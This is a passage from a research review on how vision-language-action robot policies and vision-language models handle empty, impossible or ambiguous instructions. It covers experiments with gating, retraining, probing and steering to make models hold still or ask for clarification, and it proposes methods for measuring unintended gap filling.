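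Most vision-language-action policies have no slot that can be left empty when an instruction omits something. Developers train them by imitation, on examples that pair camera images, the arm's position and an instruction with the demonstrator's next movement. Jang, Choi and colleagues point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) that every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still.

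The policy's training data contain no examples in which the right response is to do nothing, much as vision-language models' training data lack examples with missing pictures. The policy produces a short series of movements for any input. On a working robot, that input could be an empty instruction, because the speech recogniser dropped a sentence, or a remark from a nearby conversation.

### Six policies in one kitchen

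Jang and colleagues tested how policies respond to such inputs in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, cream cheese, a cabinet, a stove and a wine rack. The robot can perform ten tasks there, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate. All six policies had already been trained on LIBERO tasks, and one was the researchers' own version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

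The researchers used 200 starting states, 20 for each task, with the objects in slightly different positions. They ran every policy from each state several times and changed only the instruction, keeping even the random numbers the same. This makes each comparison a paired test. They sorted the episodes into four categories:

- Completion: the robot completed one of the ten tasks within 300 steps.
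- Attempt: it completed nothing, but its gripper touched an object or a fixture.
- Non-contact motion: it touched nothing, but its arm moved at least 5 centimetres.
- Non-start: it touched nothing and its arm moved less than 5 centimetres.

Only a non-start counts as holding still, and none of the 1,200 episodes with an empty instruction was a non-start. The table shows how often each policy completed its assigned task and how often it completed any task when it was given none.

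| Policy | Proper instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" | Most common task when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on cabinet |
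| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Turn on stove (5 episodes) |

With an empty instruction, SmolVLA's gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes, so its low figures don't mean that it waited. It was also the least successful policy with proper instructions, so the low figures may reflect failed attempts to turn on the stove.

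A standard test would have missed most of this, because it checks only whether the robot completes the task that belongs to the starting state. In 200 episodes with an empty instruction, the researchers' GR00T scored 6.5 per cent by that measure, but it completed some task 126 times.

Whether a robot should act on "do something" is debatable, since a person who heard it might reasonably put a bowl away. But the policies responded in much the same way to "xxx", which is meaningless. The researchers' GR00T also completed a task in more than 60 per cent of episodes after remarks such as "the coffee is hot". A safeguard that blocks movement until some text arrives would therefore stop the robot only when the instruction is empty.

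### Requests the robot cannot carry out

The two GR00T policies did respond to the words of their instructions. When Jang and colleagues gave them the instruction for a different task in the kitchen, the policies completed that task in 92.0 and 96.0 per cent of episodes. With an empty instruction and the same starting states, they completed it in only 3.0 and 5.0 per cent.

The researchers then gave the robot six requests it could not carry out, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither policy ever held still. One policy completed one of the ten tasks in 61.0 per cent of episodes, and the other did so in 73.0 per cent. Naming absent objects, as in "turn on the television", made no clear difference. The researchers tested such requests only on their version of GR00T, which completed a task in 63.5 per cent of episodes. Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction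 determines which task these policies perform but not whether they start.

That conclusion rests on tests of two policies with the same design in one simulated kitchen. The empty-instruction result held for five families of policy, but it also comes from simulation.

### Three attempts to keep the robot still

The first remedy was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It did not keep any policy from starting to move. Three policies completed more tasks without being asked, and SmolVLA's success with proper instructions fell from 75.5 to 1.0 per cent. A policy trained only on instructions that name a task has had no examples of instructions that set a condition for acting. The researchers tried only one wording, but they cite a similar result from Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, where prompts to check an instruction's premise did not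 change policies' behaviour in a consistent, selective way.

The second remedy was a gate that compares two plans. Before the robot moves, the policy plans its first movements once with the instruction and once with an empty string. If the distance d between the plans is no greater than a threshold τ, the words have made little difference and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. To set τ for each policy, Jang and colleagues repeated the same instruction with different random numbers and chose a value that 95 per cent of the chance differences fell below. For their GR00T, τ was 1.179. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something", 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for proper instructions.

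The gate worked well for five of the six policies. It held them still in at least 96 per cent of episodes without a task and wrongly stopped them in at most 5 per cent of episodes with a proper instruction. For π0.5, however, it let through 34.0 per cent of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22.0 per cent of the proper instructions. The blocked instructions were mostly for three tasks, including the one π0.5 most often performed by default. The method itself has this weakness, because the two plans look alike when a user asks for what the robot would have done anyway.

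The third remedy was further training. The researchers replaced about 15 per cent of the instructions in GR00T's training examples with empty strings, neutral remarks or random letters, and made holding still the correct response. In 1,800 episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the policies from three separate training runs never completed a task and almost never touched anything. But the arm often drifted slowly. Depending on the input, 87.5 to 100 per cent of episodes were non-starts for one run, 25 to 81 per cent for another and 1 to 57 per cent for the third.

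These policies still completed a task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes when the request named an absent object, about as often as the version without the extra training. They had learned to recognise non-tasks by their wording, and "turn on the television" is worded like a task. Jang and colleagues write that no remedy stopped the robot on requests it couldn't carry out, but the experiments they list test such requests only on the retrained policies. The gate would presumably let through any impossible request that changes the robot's first movements.

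### When the instruction names another object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave robots clear requests for items in plain view, which left no gap to fill. They used LIBERO-Object, where the robot has to put a grocery item in a basket and each of the ten tasks has its own arrangement of six items. The researchers kept the arrangement and changed the item requested, for example from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk". They repeated the test with real robots in six scenes. The table shows which item the robot went for.

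| Setting | Policy | Item named now | Original item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots usually completed the wrong task successfully. On the real robot, GR00T delivered the original item in 90.8 per cent of trials and the requested one in 3.3 per cent. No people took the test, but a person who heard "pick up the milk" would be unlikely to hand over the ketchup beside it.

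GR00T N1.7 thus followed changed instructions almost every time in the kitchen and almost never with the groceries. The likely reason, as in Xie and Alanwar's conflict experiments, is that the arrangement of the groceries reveals the usual task and the kitchen does not. Differences between separately trained policies can't be the whole explanation, because a single policy that Xie and Alanwar tested on both kinds of scene followed 98 per cent of changed instructions in one kind and none in the other.

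Language still affected the policies, even in the trials with groceries. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, GR00T's success at the original task fell from 98.5 to 52.8 per cent. Replacing only the names of objects with random nouns lowered it to 94.4 per cent. So an instruction in the familiar form helped the policy perform its routine, but the noun had little effect on which item it picked up.

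### Finding the named object inside the policy

Jiang and colleagues next asked whether the new item's name had been lost somewhere inside the policy. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity. For each of 60 combinations of ten scenes and six requested items, they recorded the numbers that π0.5 and GR00T used to represent the words of the instruction, and averaged them into one list, x. A probe computes a score for every item,

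score = xW + b

and predicts the one with the highest score. The researchers fitted the weights W and the offsets b on some of the combinations and tested the probe on others. It identified the requested item almost perfectly, including when the policy went on to pick up something else.

This rules out the explanation that the policy discards the name, but little else. The instructions differed only in the name of the item, and the probe read the activity for those words, so a policy would have to erase part of its input for the probe to fail. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't establish whether the policy connects a name such as "milk" to an object in the picture or uses it to choose a movement.

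Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the planned movements. In the LIBERO tasks, the instruction's share was about 26 to 28 per cent for π0.5 and 19 to 23 per cent for GR00T. A small share is weak evidence of small influence, since one word is enough to specify an item. They also found that before training on these tasks, the policies' internal activity for an instruction varied mainly with the requested item, but afterwards it varied mainly with the scene. That fits a policy that has learned to go by the arrangement of the scene, but they say they have not shown that the change causes the errors.

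Finally, they checked which part of the picture π0.5 linked to the item's name. When the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the name stayed on the tomato sauce. This is one example, and newer work suggests it may not be typical.

### Habit tied to the scene or to the words

Gap filling depends on what the instruction does say, whereas a scene habit is a routine that the surroundings trigger whatever the instruction says. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, express the difference in terms of what determines the action A:

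intended policy: π(A | U, T)  shortcut policy: π(A | U, Z)

U is what the robot needs to see to do the job, T is the task in the instruction, and Z is an irrelevant visual cue that happened to accompany the task in training. In the experiment, Z was the camera angle. The policies were trained on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle, and then tested with the angles swapped. Some policies performed the task that matched the angle instead of the one in the instruction.

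SmolVLA did not do this, but a version with a different vision-language model, trained on the same demonstrations, was strongly affected. The training data alone therefore did not determine which policies behaved this way. During training, Gerigk and colleagues reduced the behavior by repeatedly altering the visual signals that revealed the task, so that the words became the more reliable guide. Policies trained this way followed the instruction more often in simulation and on real robots.

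A policy can also learn to associate an item's name with a place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies with the groceries and recorded where the gripper first closed. They requested an item other than the scene's usual one. It was in view, but not where it had stood in training. The gripper could close on the scene's usual item, at the requested item's old place, or on the requested item itself.

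| Policy | Scene's usual item | Requested item's old place | Requested item |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15.0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18.0% | 78.5% | 1.0% |

The first three mostly acted on the scene rather than the instruction. The other three clearly responded to the request, but they reached for the place associated with the item's name in training, which now held something else. Counting only whether a robot fetches the right item would make all six look equally insensitive to the instruction.

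The result for π0.5 is hard to reconcile with the trials by Jiang and colleagues, in which it usually went for the original item. One possible reason is that the groceries have only two training places. Jiang and colleagues asked for each of the other items in the scene, and some of those must have shared a training place with the original item. In those cases, a robot that went to the requested item's old place would have picked up the original one. This can't explain the whole difference, because a policy that always did this would often have picked up a third item, and π0.5 almost never did so in their trials. Different training may account for the rest.

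### A policy that locates the object and reaches elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues also moved the requested item without changing the instruction. Five policies reached for its old position in 796 of 800 episodes. π0.5 found the moved item in 42 of 200 episodes, and its attention from the item's name usually shifted to the item's new position. BBQ sauce, the item in Jiang and colleagues' example, was an exception.

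They then tested whether π0.5 used that information. The instruction can reach the parts of the network that plan movements either directly or through the parts that represent the picture. The researchers blocked each route in turn, using a stricter count that left out episodes where the item had moved to the other training place.

With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved item in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the picture lowered this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the policy did use the picture, but the direct route steered the arm towards the item's old place. When nothing had moved, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the right item in 199 of 200 episodes. In training, finding an item and remembering its place had always led to the same movement, so training had not favoured either one.

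This led to a correction that needs no retraining. If v is the movement the policy would normally make, v_g the part due to the route through the picture and v_d the part due to the direct route, the robot instead makes the movement

v + 5v_g − v_d

Blocking the direct route raised π0.5's success rate on tasks with moved groceries from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while its success rate on the usual LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. This is much stronger evidence about the cause than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the policy's internal signals and the robot's behaviour changed with them. However, blocking the direct route had no such effect in π0.

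### Which results look like gap filling

The grocery experiments support habit as the explanation. The instructions were complete and the items were visible, so the robot had no missing information to infer when it delivered ketchup instead of milk.

The kitchen results are harder to classify. GR00T followed changed instructions almost perfectly, which rules out the possibility that the kitchen itself triggers one fixed task. When the instruction is empty, a rational listener has only the prior to go on, so performing a common task might count as a crude form of gap filling. But the researchers' GR00T had trained on exactly 20 demonstrations of each kitchen task. A prior that matched this training would give every task a probability of 0.1, yet two tasks made up 97 of its 126 completions. Under that prior, any task it chose would have a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, so the rule for when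 to ask would favour waiting or asking unless a mistake did almost no harm.

The default tasks also differed between policies that started from the same 200 states, so they reflect how each policy was built and trained more than anything in the scene. The starting states did not help the policies guess the intended task either. Among the five policies that regularly completed tasks, only 7 to 10 per cent of completed tasks belonged to the starting state, about what choosing at random among ten tasks would give.

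A robot asked to perform an impossible action or use an absent object might fill the gap by substituting the nearest thing it can do, such as turning on the stove when told to "turn on the television". Jang and colleagues found that each sentence naming an absent object led to a similar pattern of outcomes in all three retrained policies and in the version without that training, which suggests that the wording still influenced which task the robot chose. But the two GR00T policies chose different tasks when asked for impossible actions, and the researchers did not settle why.

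Xie and Alanwar came closest to testing ordinary incomplete instructions when they removed words from requests for other tasks in the shared kitchen. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the requested task in 67 per cent of episodes and π0.5 in 77 per cent. These policies can evidently recover a task from part of its description, but perhaps only because the remaining words were enough to identify a familiar instruction. "Put the bowl on the" would be a better test, because the bowl can go on the stove, the plate or the cabinet. A policy that fills gaps should choose one of those three, while one that runs a default routine might put the wine bottle on the rack.

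## Training, prompting and steering models to ask or list alternatives

RUMS required models to ask a question, so it showed that they can ask about the right thing, but not that they can tell when a question is needed. Researchers have tried to improve that judgement by training models on ambiguous questions and by altering their internal activity as they write. When one of these changes stops a model from guessing, it also provides evidence about why the model guessed.

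### Clear questions made unclear

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ClearVQA, a dataset of about 21,000 unclear questions. They took existing questions about photographs, kept long ones whose answers people mostly agreed on, and had GPT-4 make each one unclear in one of three ways.

| What became unclear | Original question | Spoiled question |
|---|---|---|
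| The referent | What material the umbrellas in the picture are made of | "What material used to make them?" |
| What the user wants to know | Which popular city has this type of bus | "Where this type of bus can be found?" |
| The spelling | Why we would suspect that "these bears" are male and female | The same, with "these beers" |

GPT-4 also wrote a clarifying question for each altered question, such as whether "bush" means the "bus" in the picture. The dataset keeps the original questions, so it records the intended meaning of each altered one, which RACQUET could not do.

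Jian and colleagues used this material to train LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate conversations in which it asked a clarifying question, received a yes or no, and then answered. The data also included clear questions with direct answers. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same question and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Each pair contained a clarifying question and a direct answer. The clarifying question counted as the better reply when the user's question was unclear, and the direct answer did when it was clear.

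On a test with equal numbers of clear and unclear questions, the larger trained model (13 billion parameters) asked for clarification on 54 per cent of the unclear ones, up from 45 per cent after the first stage alone. GPT-4o, prompted to ask for clarification when a question seemed ambiguous, did so on 44 per cent.

The two models differed more in how often they asked needlessly. Of the trained model's questions, 94 per cent were about unclear items, compared with 71 per cent of GPT-4o's. In a test with equal numbers of clear and unclear items, that means the trained model queried about 3.5 per cent of the clear ones and GPT-4o about 18.5 per cent.

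Asking also led to better answers. GPT-4 played the user, and the model could ask up to three yes-or-no questions before answering. The trained model's answers scored 37.9 out of 100, against 31.9 for the untrained version. The trained model scored 31.6 when it had to answer directly, so the improvement came from the questions and replies rather than from better answering in general.

Misspelled questions gained the most, at 9.3 points, while those that left the user's purpose unclear gained 4.5. Jian and colleagues suggest that misspellings are easier to clear up by combining the text with the picture. But this also means that misspelled questions need clarification from the user least. Someone who sees a photograph of a bus and reads "bush" can usually answer without asking, and under the rule for when to ask, they should. ClearVQA still gives credit for asking, so it trains models to ask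 some unnecessary questions.

Other items may not need a question either. Riedler and colleagues had an annotator check 1,928 of the questions with supposedly unclear referents, who found 51.6 per cent ambiguous and 32.8 per cent clear, and judged the rest uncertain or of poor quality. Jian and colleagues' volunteers had accepted a much larger share as ambiguous, so the standard evidently depends on who applies it. Some of the direct answers that counted against the trained model were probably appropriate.

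### A different response for each level of ambiguity

ClearVQA teaches a model to choose between answering and asking. Jang and Kim's AQuA dataset adds the options of naming an assumption and listing alternatives. Its levels depend on how many objects stand out in the photograph, according to a score that weights size at 0.7 and distance from the centre at 0.3.

| Level | Objects that stand out | Example | Expected response |
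|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number, but the question names its object | "What food is on the baking tray?" | Answer directly |
| 1 | One | "How many pillows are on it?", with one large bed | Say what "it" refers to, then answer |
| 2 | Two or three | "What is on this plate?", with two plates | Answer for each |
| 3 | Five or more | "What color is this food truck?", with several trucks | Ask which one |

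GPT-5 wrote the questions and reference answers. Jang and Kim trained two small open models on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The table shows how often each model gave the expected kind of response. Some models also received a prompt that described the four kinds of response and when to use them.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
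| GPT-5, with the prompt | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the prompt | 99.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after the first stage | 99.6% | 92.2% | 61.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after both stages | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| InternVL3-2B, after both stages | 98.8% | 80.0% | 59.7% | 78.0% |

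The first stage was again imitation. In the second, the model wrote four replies to each question and GPT-5-mini scored them. The right kind of response received 1 point, or 0.7 if it contained a factual error, and any other response received 0. Training then made the higher-scoring replies more likely. Using only 60 questions in this stage raised Qwen's score at level 2 by 21 points and lowered it at level 1 by 15. When Jang and Kim used 120 questions, the level 1 score recovered to 86.4 per cent but the level 2 score fell to 73.3, which suggests that gains in one kind of response came partly at the expense of the other.

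Giving GPT-5 the rules helped much less on levels 2 and 3 than training helped a far smaller model. Jang and Kim also had GPT-5 judge and revise its own replies ten times according to the rules. It reached 95 per cent on level 1 but only 43 per cent on level 2 and 19 per cent on level 3. A lack of instructions therefore can't be the only reason it rarely asked.

Another possible reason is that GPT-5 applied the rules but placed the boundary between levels differently. People do this too, since their choices matched the dataset's labels for only 64 per cent of the items at each of levels 2 and 3. The trained Qwen model matched 82 per cent at level 2 and 86 per cent at level 3. It agrees with the labels more often than people do because it has learned the dataset's own rule, including its arbitrary boundary between listing and asking.

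It may also have learned to recognise how the questions are worded. GPT-5 wrote the questions for each level from separate instructions, which could leave traces in the phrasing. Riedler and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell level 2 from levels 0 and 1 with 83.7 per cent accuracy from the question text alone.

### Adding a direction to the internal state

Steering adds a direction to a model's internal state, as Song and colleagues did to change which object a model named, and so alters its behaviour without retraining. Riedler and colleagues took pairs of replies to the same question, one that asked or listed alternatives and one that settled on a single reading. They subtracted the model's internal numbers for the second reply (h⁻) from those for the first (h⁺), and averaged the differences over N pairs:

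v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The result is a direction that separates the two ways of replying. To steer the model, they added a multiple of it to the internal state, h, at every step:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards asking or listing, and a negative α towards answering directly. Replies that ask tend to differ from direct answers in length and vocabulary, which could distort the direction. In the main version of the method, the researchers therefore presented the two replies as options A and B in one prompt, so each pair of texts differed only in the final letter.

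They tested three open models with about 8 billion parameters each, using ClearVQA for asking and AQuA's level 2 for listing alternatives. On ambiguous ClearVQA questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification in 3 per cent of cases with steering alone, 44 per cent with only a one-sentence instruction to ask if the question was ambiguous, and 92 per cent with both.

Most of that increase was indiscriminate. Riedler and colleagues measured behavioural accuracy, the share of all questions on which a model asks or lists alternatives when it should and answers directly when it should. With equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, a model that always asked would score 50 per cent, as would one that never asked. Adding steering to the instruction made Qwen3-VL ask twice as often but lowered its score from 63.0 to 51.3 per cent, hardly better than always asking.

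The researchers then used a classifier to choose the steering direction. The classifier used Qwen3-VL's internal state after the question to predict whether the question was ambiguous. They steered towards asking or listing if it predicted ambiguity, and away from it otherwise. They call the complete method AmbiSteer. The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets.

| Method | Asks or lists when ambiguous | Asks or lists when clear | Behavioural accuracy |
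|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and steering | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| Instruction, steering and classifier | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

The instruction alone, the simplest remedy, averaged about 62 per cent, so the classifier's advantage over it is 15 points, slightly less than the 18 points in the table.

On ClearVQA, most of the remaining errors occurred when the classifier misjudged the question. When the researchers replaced its predictions with the correct labels, behavioural accuracy rose from 73–75 per cent to 87–96 per cent. On AQuA, the models more often gave the wrong kind of response even though the classifier was right.

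Listing alternatives also gives a model more chances to describe something incorrectly. An annotator compared AmbiSteer's replies with the photographs for 50 ambiguous AQuA questions per model. Depending on the model, 9 to 16 of the 50 replies listed the alternatives as they should but contained a factual error.

### The price of fewer misreadings

An even mix of clear and ambiguous questions understates how tiresome over-asking would be in practice. If one request in ten were ambiguous, then at the average rates in the table, steering without the classifier would catch about nine of the ten ambiguities in 100 requests, but would also produce 60 needless questions or lists. Steering with the classifier would catch about seven and produce 15. Dropping the classifier would therefore mean catching roughly one more ambiguity but interrupting users 44 more times. That would be worthwhile only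 if a missed ambiguity did about 35 times as much harm as a needless question.

One such case might be a robot about to throw something away. The same calculation can lead to different choices of system for different uses. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system for querying cancer genomics data. In one test, the system caught every ambiguity that would have changed a result, but it also interrupted 13 queries that needed no clarification. The machine-learning system it was compared with interrupted far fewer and was more accurate overall, but it let through one query whose ambiguity affected the result. Someone exploring the data casually and someone about to publish a finding might reasonably choose different systems.

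Developers can penalise asking during training. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators answer a model's question and then judge whether the final reply gives them what they expected. If a direct answer would have served equally well, the direct answer is preferred. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) found that training a model to ask need not make it ask about everything. After learning to clarify questions about tables, a language model asked for clarification on only 5.6 and 9.4 per cent of the questions in two ordinary sets it had not seen in training.

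### Whether the questions are worth answering

The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of the burden on users, because some questions are much more useful than others. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, as models asked more questions, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask better questions about requests for images. They removed 1 to 15 details from a full description of a photograph and let the model question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The reward was the share of those details that appeared in the model's final description.

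With one question allowed per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent of the details and the untrained model 27.7 per cent. With no questions allowed, the trained model recovered 13.6 per cent and the untrained model 14.8 per cent, so training improved the model's questions but not its guesses. Training also did not teach the model when to stop asking. When the trained model could decide for itself, it asked fewer questions than there were missing details and recovered fewer of them.

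In a study with 76 people, the models kept asking questions until the person wanted to see the image. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per image with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's images were closer to the photograph people were trying to reproduce. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but the whole task took 440 seconds instead of 534. People may be willing to answer questions for as long as they feel the questions are needed, in which case a few good ones would end the conversation sooner. The participants could earn a bonus and look at the photograph, so they were probably more patient and surer of what they wanted than most users.

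### What the changes reveal about guessing

Poor vision is not the main reason that untrained models guess. Training greatly changed how LLaVA and Qwen handled ambiguity, but training on ClearVQA barely changed how well LLaVA answered directly, and training on AQuA raised the share of Qwen's replies that were faithful to the picture only from 79.9 to 81.1 per cent.

Models can ask for clarification. A one-sentence instruction made Qwen3-VL do so in almost half of the ambiguous cases. Prompts affect other models less predictably. The hint in RACQUET made GPT-4o acknowledge ambiguity more often and Molmo less often.

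The steering results suggest that a model's willingness to ask is separate from its recognition of ambiguity. Steering with the direction that Riedler and colleagues found made models ask and list alternatives far more often on both clear and ambiguous questions, so the direction seems to represent a style of reply rather than a judgement about the question. That judgement had to come from the classifier, which may have relied on patterns that the model itself does not use when it decides.

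The success of training is consistent with the idea that models guess because their original training contained too few clarifying questions, but it doesn't establish this, since training can instil a habit regardless of why the model lacked it. A stronger test would train a second copy of the model on the same photographs with direct answers only. Ahmed and colleagues included a comparison of this kind for missing pictures and found that general practice in refusing did not help. Neither ClearVQA nor AQuA includes such a comparison.

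*STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier research that linked training on human ratings to fewer follow-up questions. Yet the second stage of ClearVQA's training, which also teaches the model to prefer some replies to others, raised the rate of asking from 45 to 54 per cent. If rating-based training makes models reluctant to ask, the cause is likely to be which replies get higher ratings rather than the method itself.

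None of these studies measured the probability the models assigned to each possible referent, so we can't tell whether training corrected the prior in the noisy-channel account or only the failure to ask. A model that learns to ask "Which bus?" may have become less certain that the user means the largest one, or it may be just as certain as before and have only learned to ask when a picture is crowded.

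### New kinds of gap

The gains carry over best to material that resembles the training data. Jang and Kim's trained models did about as well on photographs from another collection, but GPT-5 had written the questions about those photographs by the same procedure. Jian and colleagues' larger model asked for clarification on 41 per cent of 400 ambiguous questions written by people, compared with 54 per cent of the spoiled questions. Asking still improved its answers, by 4.4 points on the questions written by people and 6.3 points on the spoiled ones.

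In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained models on a different, harder kind of gap, in which the picture and the question are each clear but the answer depends on something outside the picture. For instance, telling whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year may require knowing where the photographer was. The system first decides whether to ask for clarification and, if so, writes a question.

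When Cao and colleagues applied the trained system to ClearVQA, its decisions about whether to ask were right only 47 to 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, although they conclude that it had learned general patterns for when to ask. The best version, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked about 80.5 per cent of the unclear questions and, judging by its other scores, roughly 75 per cent of the clear ones. Its share of correct final answers still rose from 8.3 to 34.5 per cent. The ability to ask useful questions carried over to ClearVQA, where a simulated user answered them and could not get tired of doing so.

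AmbiSteer does not answer this question, because Riedler and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each dataset and did not test either classifier on the other dataset. None of these studies tested their trained or steered models on missing pictures, half-heard words or instructions to a robot. ClearVQA could provide a first answer with little extra work. Jian and colleagues trained on unclear referents, unclear purposes and misspellings together, so training a model on only two of these and testing it on the third would show whether it can recognise a kind it was not trained on.

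## How to measure unintended gap filling

When a model correctly guesses which of three computers a user means, it gets the same mark as when it understands a request. Most tests also contain few incomplete requests, so a model's performance on them barely affects its overall score. Suppose a model gets 96 per cent of complete requests right but only 35 per cent of incomplete ones. If 5 in every 100 test items are incomplete, it scores 93 per cent overall, and someone who sees only that score on a leaderboard is unlikely to realise that the model fails most incomplete requests.

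Accuracy also doesn't show what the model did when it failed. Jang and colleagues note that the usual success rate for robots gives the same score to a robot that held still and one that completed a task nobody requested. A test of gap filling needs a known intention for every item, a complete version to compare with, and a record of what the model did.

### Building the pairs

The desk with three computers can serve as an example. Suppose that only one of them is silver.

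1. Record the full intention first, here "Turn off the silver computer", and mark that computer in the photograph.
2. Remove or corrupt the one part that decides the meaning. Without "silver", the request fits all three machines.
3. Keep the complete version, with the same photograph, as a control.
4. Show people both versions, but never both to the same person, and let them reply freely.
5. Give the model both versions in separate conversations and classify its replies.
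6. Wherever the model settled on one computer, compare it with the marked one.

Recording the intention first also lets evaluators judge the model's questions. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks, checks for questions about details that were never removed. If an instruction doesn't say which computer to use, asking whether to save the open files doesn't help the model find the right one.

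Deleting a word doesn't always make a question ambiguous. An annotator who checked ClearVQA's questions for Riedler and colleagues found only about half of those meant to be unclear ambiguous. Researchers can identify the ones that are still clear by collecting people's replies to the incomplete version. If nearly everyone assumes the same computer is meant, a model that assumes this too has made a reasonable guess. Testoni and colleagues collected four human replies per question, which is enough to spot a question that everyone finds clear but too few to estimate what share of people would ask for clarification.

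The wording alone can reveal which versions are incomplete, as it often does in AQuA. The problem is smaller in ClearVQA, where Riedler and colleagues' text-only classifier was right 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. To avoid such clues, a tester can pair the same words with two different pictures, such as "Turn off the computer" with a picture of one computer on a desk and a picture of three.

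### Classifying the replies

Testers can sort responses into the five types described at the start of this report (acting, naming an assumption, listing, asking and declining), but they need rules for borderline cases. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on underspecified tasks, counts as asking any explicit request for information or permission that the task requires, even if nobody answers it. It doesn't count doubts in private reasoning, rhetorical questions, optional follow-ups or simply stopping.

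Under Riedler and colleagues' rule, a reply is a commitment if the model chooses a referent before asking a question, as in "The laptop is off. Is that the one you meant?" Testoni and colleagues have a rule for replies that only appear to identify the referent, such as one that repeats the user's phrase "the person on the left" when two people are on the left. The repeated phrase doesn't tell the user which person the model chose.

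A reply such as "The computer is off" doesn't reveal the model's choice either. The tester can avoid this by asking a question that has a different answer for each candidate, such as what is on the screen. With a robot, the tester can record which object it touches first.

When a model fills a gap wrongly but openly states its guess, such as "I'm turning off the laptop by the window", the user can correct it, so this error needs to be counted separately from confident misreadings.

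### Finding where a filling came from

Suppose noise hides the start of a word, so that a user's request for an object comes through as "-ate", and the model chooses the plate in the picture. The model may have used the picture, or it may choose "plate" whatever the picture shows. To find out, the tester repeats the incomplete instruction with a picture that shows a crate and no plate, and then with no picture.

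| Picture of a plate | Picture of a crate | No picture | Likely source of the filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | Crate | Asks | The picture |
| Plate | Plate | Plate | Habits of language |
| Plate | Crate | Plate | The picture if there is one, otherwise habit |
| Plate | Plate | Asks | Habit, but only when some picture is present |

A model that fills a gap from the picture may still be wrong, since the user may want something out of view. The test identifies the source of the guess, but the tester can judge whether the guess was correct only by comparing it with the user's recorded intention. The same method can test whether salience affects the guess. If the model chooses the largest computer, the tester can edit the photograph so that a different computer is largest and see whether the choice changes.

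*Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced an object in a picture with a different one and asked models whether the original object was there. Six open models still said yes in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. A general tendency to say yes could explain some of these answers, so the test also needs questions about objects that appear in neither the original nor the edited picture.

Removing the picture can lower accuracy much more on some sets of questions than on others. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the basic questions correctly with the picture and 5 to 9 per cent without it. On the standard tests that Asadi and colleagues used, leading models kept most of their accuracy without pictures. A tester therefore has to run this check on the actual test items rather than rely on a result from another dataset.

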